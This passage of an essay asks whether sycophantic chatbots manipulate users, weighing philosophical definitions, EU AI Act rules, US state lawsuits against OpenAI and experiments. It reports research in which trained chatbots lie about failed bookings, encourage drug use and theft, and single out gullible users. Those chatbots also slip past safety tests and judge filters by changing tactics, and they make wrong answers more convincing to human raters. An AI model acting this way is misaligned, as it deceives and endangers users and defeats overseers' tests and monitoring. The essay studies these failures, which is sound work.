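Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, analysed a similar kind of indifference in human speech. Liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true and may happen to be right. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of America's founders. The orator wants to be seen as a patriot and isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs about history. A roach motel can manipulate people without making any claim, and Klenk treats bullshit as one form of manipulation.

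Frankfurt adds that bullshitters misrepresent what they are doing by hiding their indifference to the truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this doesn't require a motive, though it seems to. On its account, any process can bullshit if it produces assertions without regard to their accuracy and is rewarded for making them sound convincing, which the paper calls "bullshit without bullshitter". Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. A chatbot that flatters by reflex could produce only soft bullshit. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that whether language models bullshit depends on how they are made and what guardrails they have.

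Whether a particular model does so is therefore a matter for experiment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between how probable the model takes a statement to be and whether it asserts that statement. They estimate the first quantity by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gives each answer. An honest model scores close to 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims follow its beliefs in reverse. A model scores 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

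The main experiment took place in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant could see product data and the customer could see only prices. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product's data listed the feature the customer wanted as present, as absent or not at all. They compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed the product had the feature.

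| What the data said about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confusing it about them.

This comes close to the comparison that Klenk's test needs, because the facts changed while the customer's wish stayed the same. The trained model's answers still varied somewhat with the facts, though. They described the feature as missing in 25.8% of the cases where it was missing and in only 1.2% of the cases where it was present. The model's function seems to have been mixed, with satisfying the customer usually taking priority.

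A high index also doesn't show that a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. A salesman who says that every product has the feature, including products he knows don't have it, is lying about some of them. But he would score close to 1 because his claims don't vary with his beliefs. Liang and colleagues do attribute an "effective intent" to AI systems, meaning the outcomes that a system prioritises, but the index only measures how closely claims follow beliefs.

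They also used a language model to count vaguer forms of bullshit, such as empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. All became more common after RLHF. These counts are less reliable than the comparison with product data, because people who judged examples agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

OpenAI combined approval with other reward signals, so the effect on ChatGPT may well have been smaller than in this shop. But the shop's assistant was most likely to make unfounded claims when its data didn't cover the feature, and a chatbot faced with a brand-new theory of numbers is in a similar position.

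### Friends, entertainers and therapists

Klenk accepts that his definition counts many sales pitches as manipulative, along with parents who get small children to do things by whatever means work. He doesn't think this is a serious problem, because manipulation, as he uses the word, isn't always wrong. He is more troubled that all generative AI might count as manipulative, since the definition then couldn't distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Klenk had earlier suggested that most machines can't grasp what makes one thing a reason for another. The functional reading makes this less of an obstacle, because developers could reward replies for helping people judge claims correctly.

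Comforting a friend is a harder case. Suppose a man's father has died, and a friend tells him, "You did everything you could." If the friend says this only because it is soothing, it is manipulation by Klenk's definition, although few people would call it that. A hug, by contrast, shows the man that somebody cares about him, which is a good reason to feel less alone. A chatbot that writes "I'm here for you" may also make him feel less alone, even though nobody is there. Du and colleagues similarly describe sycophancy as a superficial imitation of empathy.

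Comedians try out material on small audiences and keep whatever gets a laugh, which is a kind of A/B testing. Klenk could reply that a funny joke reveals the reason to laugh at it, but that is less convincing for a horror film that makes people jump with a sudden noise. Frankfurt can exempt entertainers more easily. In a "bull session", friends try out opinions to see how they sound, and this isn't bullshit because nobody pretends to mean everything they say. Klenk can't simply borrow this exemption, since he thinks manipulation can be completely open. The exemption would also end once someone stopped treating the performance as a performance, as happened to the user in Moore and colleagues' study whose fiction-writing with a chatbot turned into a delusion.

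A therapist whose patient believes that the neighbours are spying on him might say how frightening that must be, without agreeing that he is being spied on. If she wants him to see that his fear makes sense given what he believes, she is showing him a reason for the feeling, not manipulating him. A chatbot might write the same sentence because users tend to like it, and by Klenk's definition that would be manipulation. Klenk accepts that the words alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, since "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. But the therapist might also have picked her sentence because clinical trials had found that it works, whether or not it reveals any reasons. Her choice would then be as indifferent to reasons as the chatbot's. Most people would still object only to the chatbot, presumably because the trials measured whether patients got better.

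## Is it enough that the user ends up worse off?

If a therapist's soothing words are acceptable because they help patients get better, a chatbot's may be objectionable because they leave users worse off. Outcome-based definitions build on this idea by counting influence as manipulation because of its effects on people's beliefs, choices or welfare, regardless of what the influencer intended or what training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses similar language when it describes growing evidence that AI systems can have "manipulative effects" through sycophancy. Such definitions work much better for Brooks, who lost three weeks and a lot of sleep to a false theory, than for users who were already becoming ill.

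### What people would believe on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a statement by whether it leads people away from what they would believe or choose in "semi-ideal" conditions. People are in these conditions with respect to a question or choice if:

- Someone has presented them with all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet.
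- They have had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question or choice is.

Tarsney defines deception and manipulation separately:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those the reader would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move the reader's behaviour further from what the reader would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.

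Endorsing something, in this sense, means judging it appropriate for one's actual circumstances. Buyers who knew everything about a used car wouldn't pay for an inspection, but they would endorse paying for one if they lacked that knowledge.

For a yes-or-no question, let p₀ be the probability someone gives to "yes" before reading a statement, p₁ the probability afterwards, and q the probability they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

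|p₁ − q| > |p₀ − q|

Suppose Brooks at first saw a 1% chance that he could break the world's encryption, and would have seen almost no chance in semi-ideal conditions. Then replies that raised his estimate to 90% were deceptive. A statement is also deceptive if it pushes someone too far in the right direction, such as from 50% to 90% when their estimate in semi-ideal conditions would be 60%.

The information that would have corrected Brooks was public, and he gave up his theory after describing it neutrally to another chatbot, which is much less help than he would have had in semi-ideal conditions. So ChatGPT's assurances were almost certainly deceptive in Tarsney's sense. They were also manipulative with respect to some of his choices, such as writing to the National Security Agency, since he would hardly have endorsed those letters if he had known all the facts. But under Tarsney's definition,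 a user whose delusion deepened without affecting any choice would be deceived but not manipulated. Under most of the other definitions, that could still count as manipulation.

Tarsney leaves out the system's mental states partly because people disagree about whether AI systems have any, but mainly because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He grants that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of situations, which would matter for predicting what it will do.

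Like Klenk, Tarsney thinks influence can bypass deliberation without being manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view of deception, holding that it always involves "process harm" because it bypasses people's capacity to decide rationally, whatever happens to them afterwards. A lie that happened to lead Brooks to a true belief would still have harmed him on that view, though on Tarsney's it would not have deceived him about that question.

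### Someone who would endorse the delusion

Tarsney uses people's own judgement as the standard because he doesn't want AI systems to be paternalistic. If the standard were what people ought to believe, a chatbot might have to conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people would justifiably conclude that vaccines are generally safe. For the same reason, semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee that people reason well or accept the information they see. Researchers could then, in principle, put people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think.

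This definition of deception gives the wrong result for delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that don't yield to conflicting evidence. Suppose a patient is 60% sure that his neighbours are spying on him, and would be 95% sure if he saw all the evidence and had a month to think about it. By this definition, a chatbot that agrees with him and raises his confidence to 80% has not deceived him, because it has moved him towards the belief he would endorse, but a chatbot that gently questions him and lowers his confidence to 40% has deceived him.

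One could reply that he should deliberate for longer than a month, until the psychosis has passed. That would probably give the right answer, but somebody would have to decide when he was well enough for his opinion to count. Tarsney wants to avoid this kind of outside judgement about who is rational. Brooks is an easier case because he could still change his mind.

Whether a sentence "tends to" mislead can depend on who reads it. Most people who read that their idea is brilliant don't become deluded, so the sentence has little tendency to mislead users in general, but it may strongly tend to mislead a particular user after two weeks of similar praise. Tarsney's definition refers to the person addressed, which suggests that the sentence's tendency to mislead that user is what matters, and that the same sentence can be deceptive in one conversation and harmless in another.

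To test a system, Tarsney would measure people's beliefs before and after they read its output, and compare both with what they believe in conditions as close to semi-ideal as practicable. He estimates this would take at least thousands of hours of human work per model, so he proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context. An average over thousands of ordinary users could also miss delusional spirals, which may be very severe for a few people and absent for everyone else.

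### Worse off than what?

Definitions based on welfare need a baseline. Under the usual test of harm, which Carroll and colleagues take from Richens and colleagues, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. With a chatbot, it is unclear what would have happened instead. The user might have received a sober reply, asked another chatbot, talked to a friend or gone to bed.

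An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose we could score how strongly people hold a delusional belief, from 0 to 100. One user is healthy, starts at 10, and would stay there with a sober chatbot or no chatbot. Another is becoming ill, starts at 30, and would reach 50 with a sober chatbot or 70 with no chatbot. After three weeks with a flattering chatbot, the healthy user is at 60 and the ill user is at 80. The table shows how much of each user's delusion we would attribute to the flattering chatbot under each baseline.

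| Baseline | Healthy user | User becoming ill |
|---|---|---|
| The user's initial state | 60 − 10 = 50 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| A sober chatbot | 60 − 10 = 50 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| No chatbot | 60 − 10 = 50 | 80 − 70 = 10 |

The baselines give the same result for the healthy user but different results for the one becoming ill, and they could even differ on whether the chatbot harmed him at all. If he had ended at 65, the flattering chatbot would have left him worse off than he was at the start and worse off than a sober chatbot would have, but slightly better off than he would have been alone. Cases like his may be the most common, since chatbots seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in most of the cases Bergson and colleagues identified.

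If we use the initial state as the baseline, we blame the chatbot for the whole course of the illness. Carroll and colleagues reject that baseline for the more general reason that people change without being manipulated, often for the better. A news service that keeps its readers informed, for example, changes their beliefs every day.

In earlier work on recommendation algorithms, Carroll and others instead used "natural shifts", the changes people would have undergone without the algorithm. For the user who is becoming ill, this baseline includes the illness, so it attributes only the last 10 points to the chatbot. But it is hard to define what "without the algorithm" means. Carroll and colleagues suggest possibilities including random recommendations, a competitor's algorithm and no platform at all. A competitor is a particularly awkward baseline for chatbots, because each chatbot would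 seem to do less harm as flattery became more widespread. If every company's chatbot flattered its users equally, none would make anyone worse off than a competitor's would.

Richens and colleagues' test can use any of these alternatives, depending on what we count as the action. If the action is writing a flattering reply, the natural alternative is a sober reply, and the chatbot is responsible for 30 points. If the action is offering this user a chatbot at all, the alternative is no chatbot, and the figure is 10. The first comparison seems more relevant to manipulation because it isolates the effect of flattery. It is also what a randomised trial of more and less sycophantic chatbots would measure.

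Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method for protecting delicate states lets designers choose the baseline explicitly, by specifying how someone's beliefs or moods would naturally develop. It is meant for designing rewards, but it can also be used to judge harm. For a user becoming ill, designers would have to specify a range of outcomes, because nobody can predict exactly how an illness will develop. Suppose he was equally likely to score 60 or 80 without a chatbot. If he scores 80 with one, he is 10 points above the average, but he may be exactly where he would have been anyway. And if designers use a healthy person's beliefs as the baseline, his illness will count as harm caused by the chatbot.

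Carroll and colleagues add that any such choice involves values, for example if people would have become more politically polarised without the system. They suggest asking users in advance how they would like a system to affect them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. Delusions make this unreliable for much the same reason they are a problem for Tarsney. Brooks, for example, might well have said in mid-May that ChatGPT had changed his life for the better.

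### Honest mistakes and bad news

A definition of manipulation based only on outcomes may also be too broad. A doctor who misreads a scan gives her patient a false belief. Another doctor correctly tells a patient that his illness is incurable, which leaves him miserable for months without helping him live any longer. If leaving people worse off were enough, both doctors would have manipulated their patients.

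Tarsney's definition classifies bad news better than a welfare test does, because an accurate diagnosis moves a patient's beliefs towards those he would endorse if he had all the evidence. But the definition could still misclassify the diagnosis if hearing it affected his choices. If people who hear this diagnosis tend to spend their savings on quack cures, and would regard that as a mistake in semi-ideal conditions, then telling them the truth counts as manipulative with respect to that choice under the definition.

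Honest errors are harder for Tarsney to exclude. A chatbot that gets the date of a treaty wrong moves its readers away from the belief they would endorse, which is all his definition of deception requires. Yet elsewhere he treats "hallucination", in which language models make up facts, as a separate problem that should be easier to solve than deception. Under his definition, most hallucinations that people believe are deceptive. He might accept this, because he is proposing a stricter standard for AI than for humans, and is willing to include behaviour that we wouldn't call deceptive in a person. Such a broad standard is reasonable for safety, but it gives weaker grounds for an accusation.

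Repeatedly leaving people worse off isn't enough to count as manipulation. A common reply is that deception or manipulation requires a pattern, not just one mistake. Park and colleagues define deception as systematic for this reason, although they acknowledge that sycophancy and the imitation of common errors are less clear cases than strategic deception. Requiring a pattern would rule out the doctor who misread one scan. But a navigation app with an outdated map might send every driver towards a closed bridge, and nobody would accuse it of manipulation. Cancer doctors also deliver bad news systematically, and that isn't manipulation either.

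A sycophantic chatbot tends to err in whichever direction the user already leans, whereas the outdated map app sends drivers to the closed bridge whatever they would like to be true. This difference seems to matter, because in Chandra and colleagues' simulation a chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented it to suit the user. We could therefore require a pattern of harmful errors that follows what users believe or want. This would cover ChatGPT's treatment of Brooks and exclude the map, the misread scan and the cancer diagnosis. But the definition would no longer be purely outcome-based, because it would also depend on how the influence works.

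### The European ban

European Union lawmakers reached a similar compromise in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. It bans AI systems that influence people subliminally or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if "the objective, or the effect" is a substantial change for the worse in how a person or group behaves. The techniques must do this "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, someone "significant harm". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

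The Act's phrase "objective, or the effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary, while "purposefully" suggests that it is required. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) resolve this in favour of effects. They interpret purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to. No human needs to have intended this, and a system may, for example, have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned them because they "gamed" RLHF. The objective can be the company's or the system's own, and an effect is enough without one. In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot that its provider built to promote healthy habits pushes some users into exercising without rest or water. The ban would cover it if users could be expected to follow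 the advice and suffer something like a heart attack, and the provider had not taken suitable precautions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead argues that the word "purposefully" in the Act implies that a manipulative purpose must be proved, and that the Act therefore misses chatbots that mislead people by sounding fluent and trustworthy. The European Commission's guidelines reject that reading, but the Commission describes them as non-binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still adopt it. The guidelines themselves recommend interpreting the bans narrowly, because violating them carries the Act's highest fines.

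There is also an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It is unclear whether "incidental" means occasional or a by-product. ChatGPT's agreement with Brooks was far from occasional. If the word covers by-products, it could matter whether his conviction helped to earn approval or merely accompanied replies that earned it for other reasons. The guidelines make a similar allowance for hallucinations, especially if the company warns users, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive settings such as healthcare.

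Suppose Brooks lived in France instead of Canada. Without ChatGPT's influence, he probably would not have decided to write to the authorities, including a spy agency, about pi. According to the European Commission, regulators should normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, and the average ChatGPT user doesn't write such letters. However, regulators can also consider particular individuals when influence is highly personalised or affects vulnerable groups, and Brooks's three-week private conversation was highly personalised.

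The harm to him is harder to classify. The guidelines include psychological harm, which can build up over time without being obvious, and list several things that make harm more significant:

- its severity
- its context and cumulative effects
- its scale and intensity
- the vulnerability of the people affected
- how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed

Brooks recovered from his belief within three weeks, which counts against calling the harm significant, although he lost trust in his own judgement. Encouraging suicide or violence would clearly meet the threshold for significant harm.

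The baseline problem arises again under the ban when a user was already becoming ill. The ban requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in a person's private life. A company may not be able to foresee that a particular user will become psychotic, but it can foresee that some will. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it would be odd to treat such users as unforeseeable, particularly when they describe their symptoms to the chatbot.

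Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require any impairment of informed decision-making, because vulnerable people may already find such decisions harder. The guidelines count long-term mental impairment as a disability, so this ban might protect someone with long-standing schizophrenia, but it is less likely to cover a person in a first psychotic episode. Loneliness alone doesn't qualify. A chatbot that agrees with everyone also might not be "exploiting" anybody's illness. But in discussing discrimination, the guidelines say that companies do exploit a vulnerability if they know their system is likely to do significant harm and fail to correct it.

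### Consumer law and the state lawsuits

American consumer law also gives more weight to effects than to intentions. Under the federal standard, which many states broadly follow, a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

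Carroll and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lauren Willis, note that most federal and state laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat it as important evidence. This is a problem when an algorithm produced the message, because there is little precedent on what an algorithm can intend. Willis adds that tests based on a reasonable person work poorly when a company tailors its messages to one individual at one moment. The company may generate so many versions that it cannot monitor them all or retrieve them later.

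On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight suits as separate but coordinated, with long passages in common. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The attorneys general also cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models, and the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

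According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it failed to disclose known risks adequately. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections. The states still have to prove their allegations.

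To win on the main allegation, the states would generally have to show that OpenAI's safety claims or omissions of important facts were likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. State laws differ, and under some, what the company knew also matters. The states would not have to show that ChatGPT manipulated anyone. They could win by proving that OpenAI deceived consumers by calling ChatGPT safe while knowing that it gave dangerous medical advice, even if all of that advice came from errors rather than manipulation.

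This may make the states' task easier. Every user has different conversations with ChatGPT, but a company's public claims about safety are the same for everyone, so a court can ask how a reasonable person would understand them. The sycophancy allegation is more ambitious because it concerns why the company designed its product as it did. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, which described the sycophancy as a failure its tests had missed, suggests carelessness rather than a plan. The states could answer that a company can want users to come back without wanting them to become deluded. That would show that the company intended to increase use, but not that it intended to change anyone's beliefs about mathematics.

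Other states have used different legal grounds. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer law and also claimed negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). California's attorney general sued in November, also describing OpenAI as a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, but strict liability for a defective product usually applies even if it did.

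### The chatbot's manipulation and the company's liability

A company can therefore be liable for a chatbot that manipulated nobody. If ChatGPT praised Brooks by reflex, and his belief was a by-product, then it did not manipulate his beliefs under several definitions. OpenAI might still have been negligent in releasing a chatbot that it had reason to think would encourage people in his position. Conversely, a chatbot might learn to change users' beliefs to win their approval, even though the company had tested it carefully and nobody could have foreseen this. Under most definitions it would have manipulated them, but a court might find that the company had done nothing wrong.

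Fines are also separate from compensation. Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission points out that the bans don't affect any liability a company has for the harm itself, which depends on other European and national laws. A finding that ChatGPT had not used a banned technique would not prevent an injured user from suing OpenAI.

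The exception for incidental behaviour blurs this distinction. Suppose two companies release identical chatbots that occasionally flatter users into the same delusions. One company had tested for this and introduced reasonable safeguards, which failed. The other had done neither. Under the guidelines, perhaps only the second company's chatbot would count as using purposefully manipulative techniques. It makes sense to penalise only the careless company, but the two chatbots wrote the same replies, for the same reasons and with the same effects, so if one manipulated its users, the other did too.

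## What do models learn when they are trained on users' approval?

Whether a company took suitable precautions depends partly on what it could have known about training on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described the risks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, months before OpenAI's April 2025 update. They trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and praise political violence when simulated users rewarded them for it.

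### A chatbot and its simulated users

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 10, how each user would rate the chatbot's replies. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. Training with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. KTO suits this kind of data because real users usually rate one reply at a time instead of comparing two.

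There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs or steal, and gave high ratings to encouragement.
- In booking conversations, users wanted a flight, room, table or ticket. The booking system always failed, but they couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate later replies more highly.
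- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions, and preferred answers that matched their ideology.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, although it sometimes gave poor advice and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called this clever, told her "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings," and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

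This surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the chatbot produces, and safety training had made harmful replies rare. They found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one that was more than three times as large.

### Agreeing with a wish and changing a decision

The therapy and advice chatbots both learned to encourage harmful behaviour, but their rewards worked differently. In the therapy setting, the program that predicted ratings had instructions about what the user wanted to hear. For example, a user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending. The conversation ended after one reply, so what the user did next could not affect the rating.

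In the advice setting, a program estimated how likely the simulated user was to go ahead with a plan after reading the chatbot's reply, and that estimate was used to determine what the user did. One user was thinking of skipping a dose of the drug that kept their body from rejecting a transplanted organ. The trained chatbot wrote that missing one dose probably wouldn't make a huge difference. The user skipped it, felt wonderful and came back to say so. The chatbot could therefore gain approval by changing the user's decision.

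Kenton and colleagues' incentive-based definition fits the advice chatbot well. The user's action increased the chatbot's reward, and the chatbot made that action more likely by leaving out the risks. The therapy chatbot's users also increased its reward through their responses, but they had wanted encouragement from the start and didn't need to form a new false belief to reward it. The therapy chatbot meets the definition only if the reassurance they felt counts as a faulty mental state.

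Klenk's indifference-based definition covers both chatbots. Training favoured encouragement because it earned high ratings, whether or not users had any good reason to relapse or skip their medication. Outcome-based definitions clearly cover the advice chatbot, at least within the simulation. Training greatly increased how often its users took the harmful action, and hardly anyone with all the facts would endorse risking a transplant to avoid side effects for a day. The therapy chatbot would probably harm real people too, but the simulation stopped before its users could act.

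Neither case shows whether the chatbot intended anything, since a habit of sounding enthusiastic about risky plans could also have led to high ratings. The simulated users rated replies according to how they felt, so enthusiasm may have raised ratings immediately, whatever the users did next. Researchers could test this by having the simulated users decide at random, regardless of the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot still learned to encourage them, its effect on their decisions would not be necessary to explain the encouragement.

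The booking chatbot is closest to an ordinary liar, because telling a user that a table is booked earns a high rating only if the user believes it. But its instructions stated that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. This made it easier for the chatbot to discover that it could conceal errors, although the instructions also prohibited giving details it hadn't obtained from the booking system.

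### Singling out vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In the first therapy experiment, every user was gameable. Many people in therapy appreciate hearing difficult truths, so the team made the experiment more realistic by adding users who gave high ratings when the chatbot discouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot could also read notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

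Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. In one example, a user called Mateo had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The team gave the chatbot two versions of him, one independent and one gullible, who sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

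This comparison is close to the counterfactual test Klenk suggests for indifference. Both Mateos had the same reasons to control their anger, but the chatbot's advice changed with the kind of person who would rate it.

The chatbot may have learned to target gullible users without working out that they were easy to exploit. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues replaced the notes about gullibility with details about favourite colours. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The team suspects this is because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. Liking red doesn't make anyone vulnerable, so the chatbot needed only to learn which replies earned high ratings from users with that trait. It could do this without planning or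 understanding vulnerability, though the experiment doesn't rule either out.

A chatbot can also pick up cues during the conversation about which users are gameable. In one version of the experiment, half the users were gameable, but all users began the same way, so only their later messages could distinguish them. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It misjudged some users who would have preferred good advice and gave them bad advice. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Williams and colleagues add that the incentive to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify.

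### Why safeguards and tests missed the problem

Companies usually continue safety training while they tune a chatbot in other ways. The team tested this by mixing examples from existing safety datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests.

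The table shows three of these scores, and lower is better for each. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion sways the chatbot's answers to factual questions. The second measures how much a user's feelings about a poem, argument or solution sway the chatbot's feedback on it. The third is the chance of getting at least one toxic completion when the chatbot finishes the same sentence 25 times.

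| Chatbot | Swayed answers | Swayed feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users looked no worse than the original in tests. The booking chatbot, which had learned to lie, scored exactly the same as before, and the advice chatbot's scores improved. The chatbots' harmful habits carried over to topics they had not trained on and sometimes to other settings, as when the advice chatbot lied about bookings. The tests, which covered trivia, poems and unfinished sentences, missed these habits because they included no conversations with people who wanted encouragement to do harm.

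Reading real conversations would work better, but targeting makes this difficult too. If a chatbot harms only 2% of its users, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of those harmed (0.98⁵⁰).

Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried general instructions, a long list of principles, a five-point scale for harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

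In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles through several films. The chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a short film or a trailer, without mentioning that the system had failed. The judge often missed this tactic, even though the team had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares such fixes to whack-a-mole because each one leaves the incentive in place.

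### The chatbot's stated reasons

The team asked a therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, to see how it would justify its advice. The chatbot had been trained with users, 10% of whom were gameable, and without any written reasoning. The instructions told it to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached its root motivation.

The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. One user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job because he was so tired. The chatbot wrote that it should make the drug sound like "a necessary evil" and avoid mentioning the drug's harms. In rare cases, it wrote that it wanted control over a user or meant to exploit someone's vulnerabilities.

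The team then tried a case in which recommending the drug seemed impossible to justify, because thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. In one, it reversed the facts in its reasoning and claimed that the user would die *without* the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after people's habit of building elaborate arguments for conclusions they already favour. On this interpretation, training had already made the chatbot likely to give the harmful advice, and its reasoning was an excuse for doing so.

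Taken literally, some of these passages describe an intention to manipulate, but a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at a reply. A model instructed to give a deep motive is also likely to produce one. In Pedro's case, the chatbot wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". But its training conversations had ended after one reply, so it had never been rewarded for a user's return. This motive sounds more like a plausible story than a description of what training had rewarded.

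### Raters who accepted wrong answers

The users in these experiments were programs, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the results of training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge work the models produced before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

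People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was barely more accurate. To see whether mistakes had become harder to spot, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. For the reading task, they trained the model with two reward models. With the one that predicted how people would judge similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the one trained on ordinary users' ratings of chatbots, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

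The reading model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented more convincing statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted itself less often. These tactics won approval by making people believe the answer, though those people were raters rather than users like Brooks.

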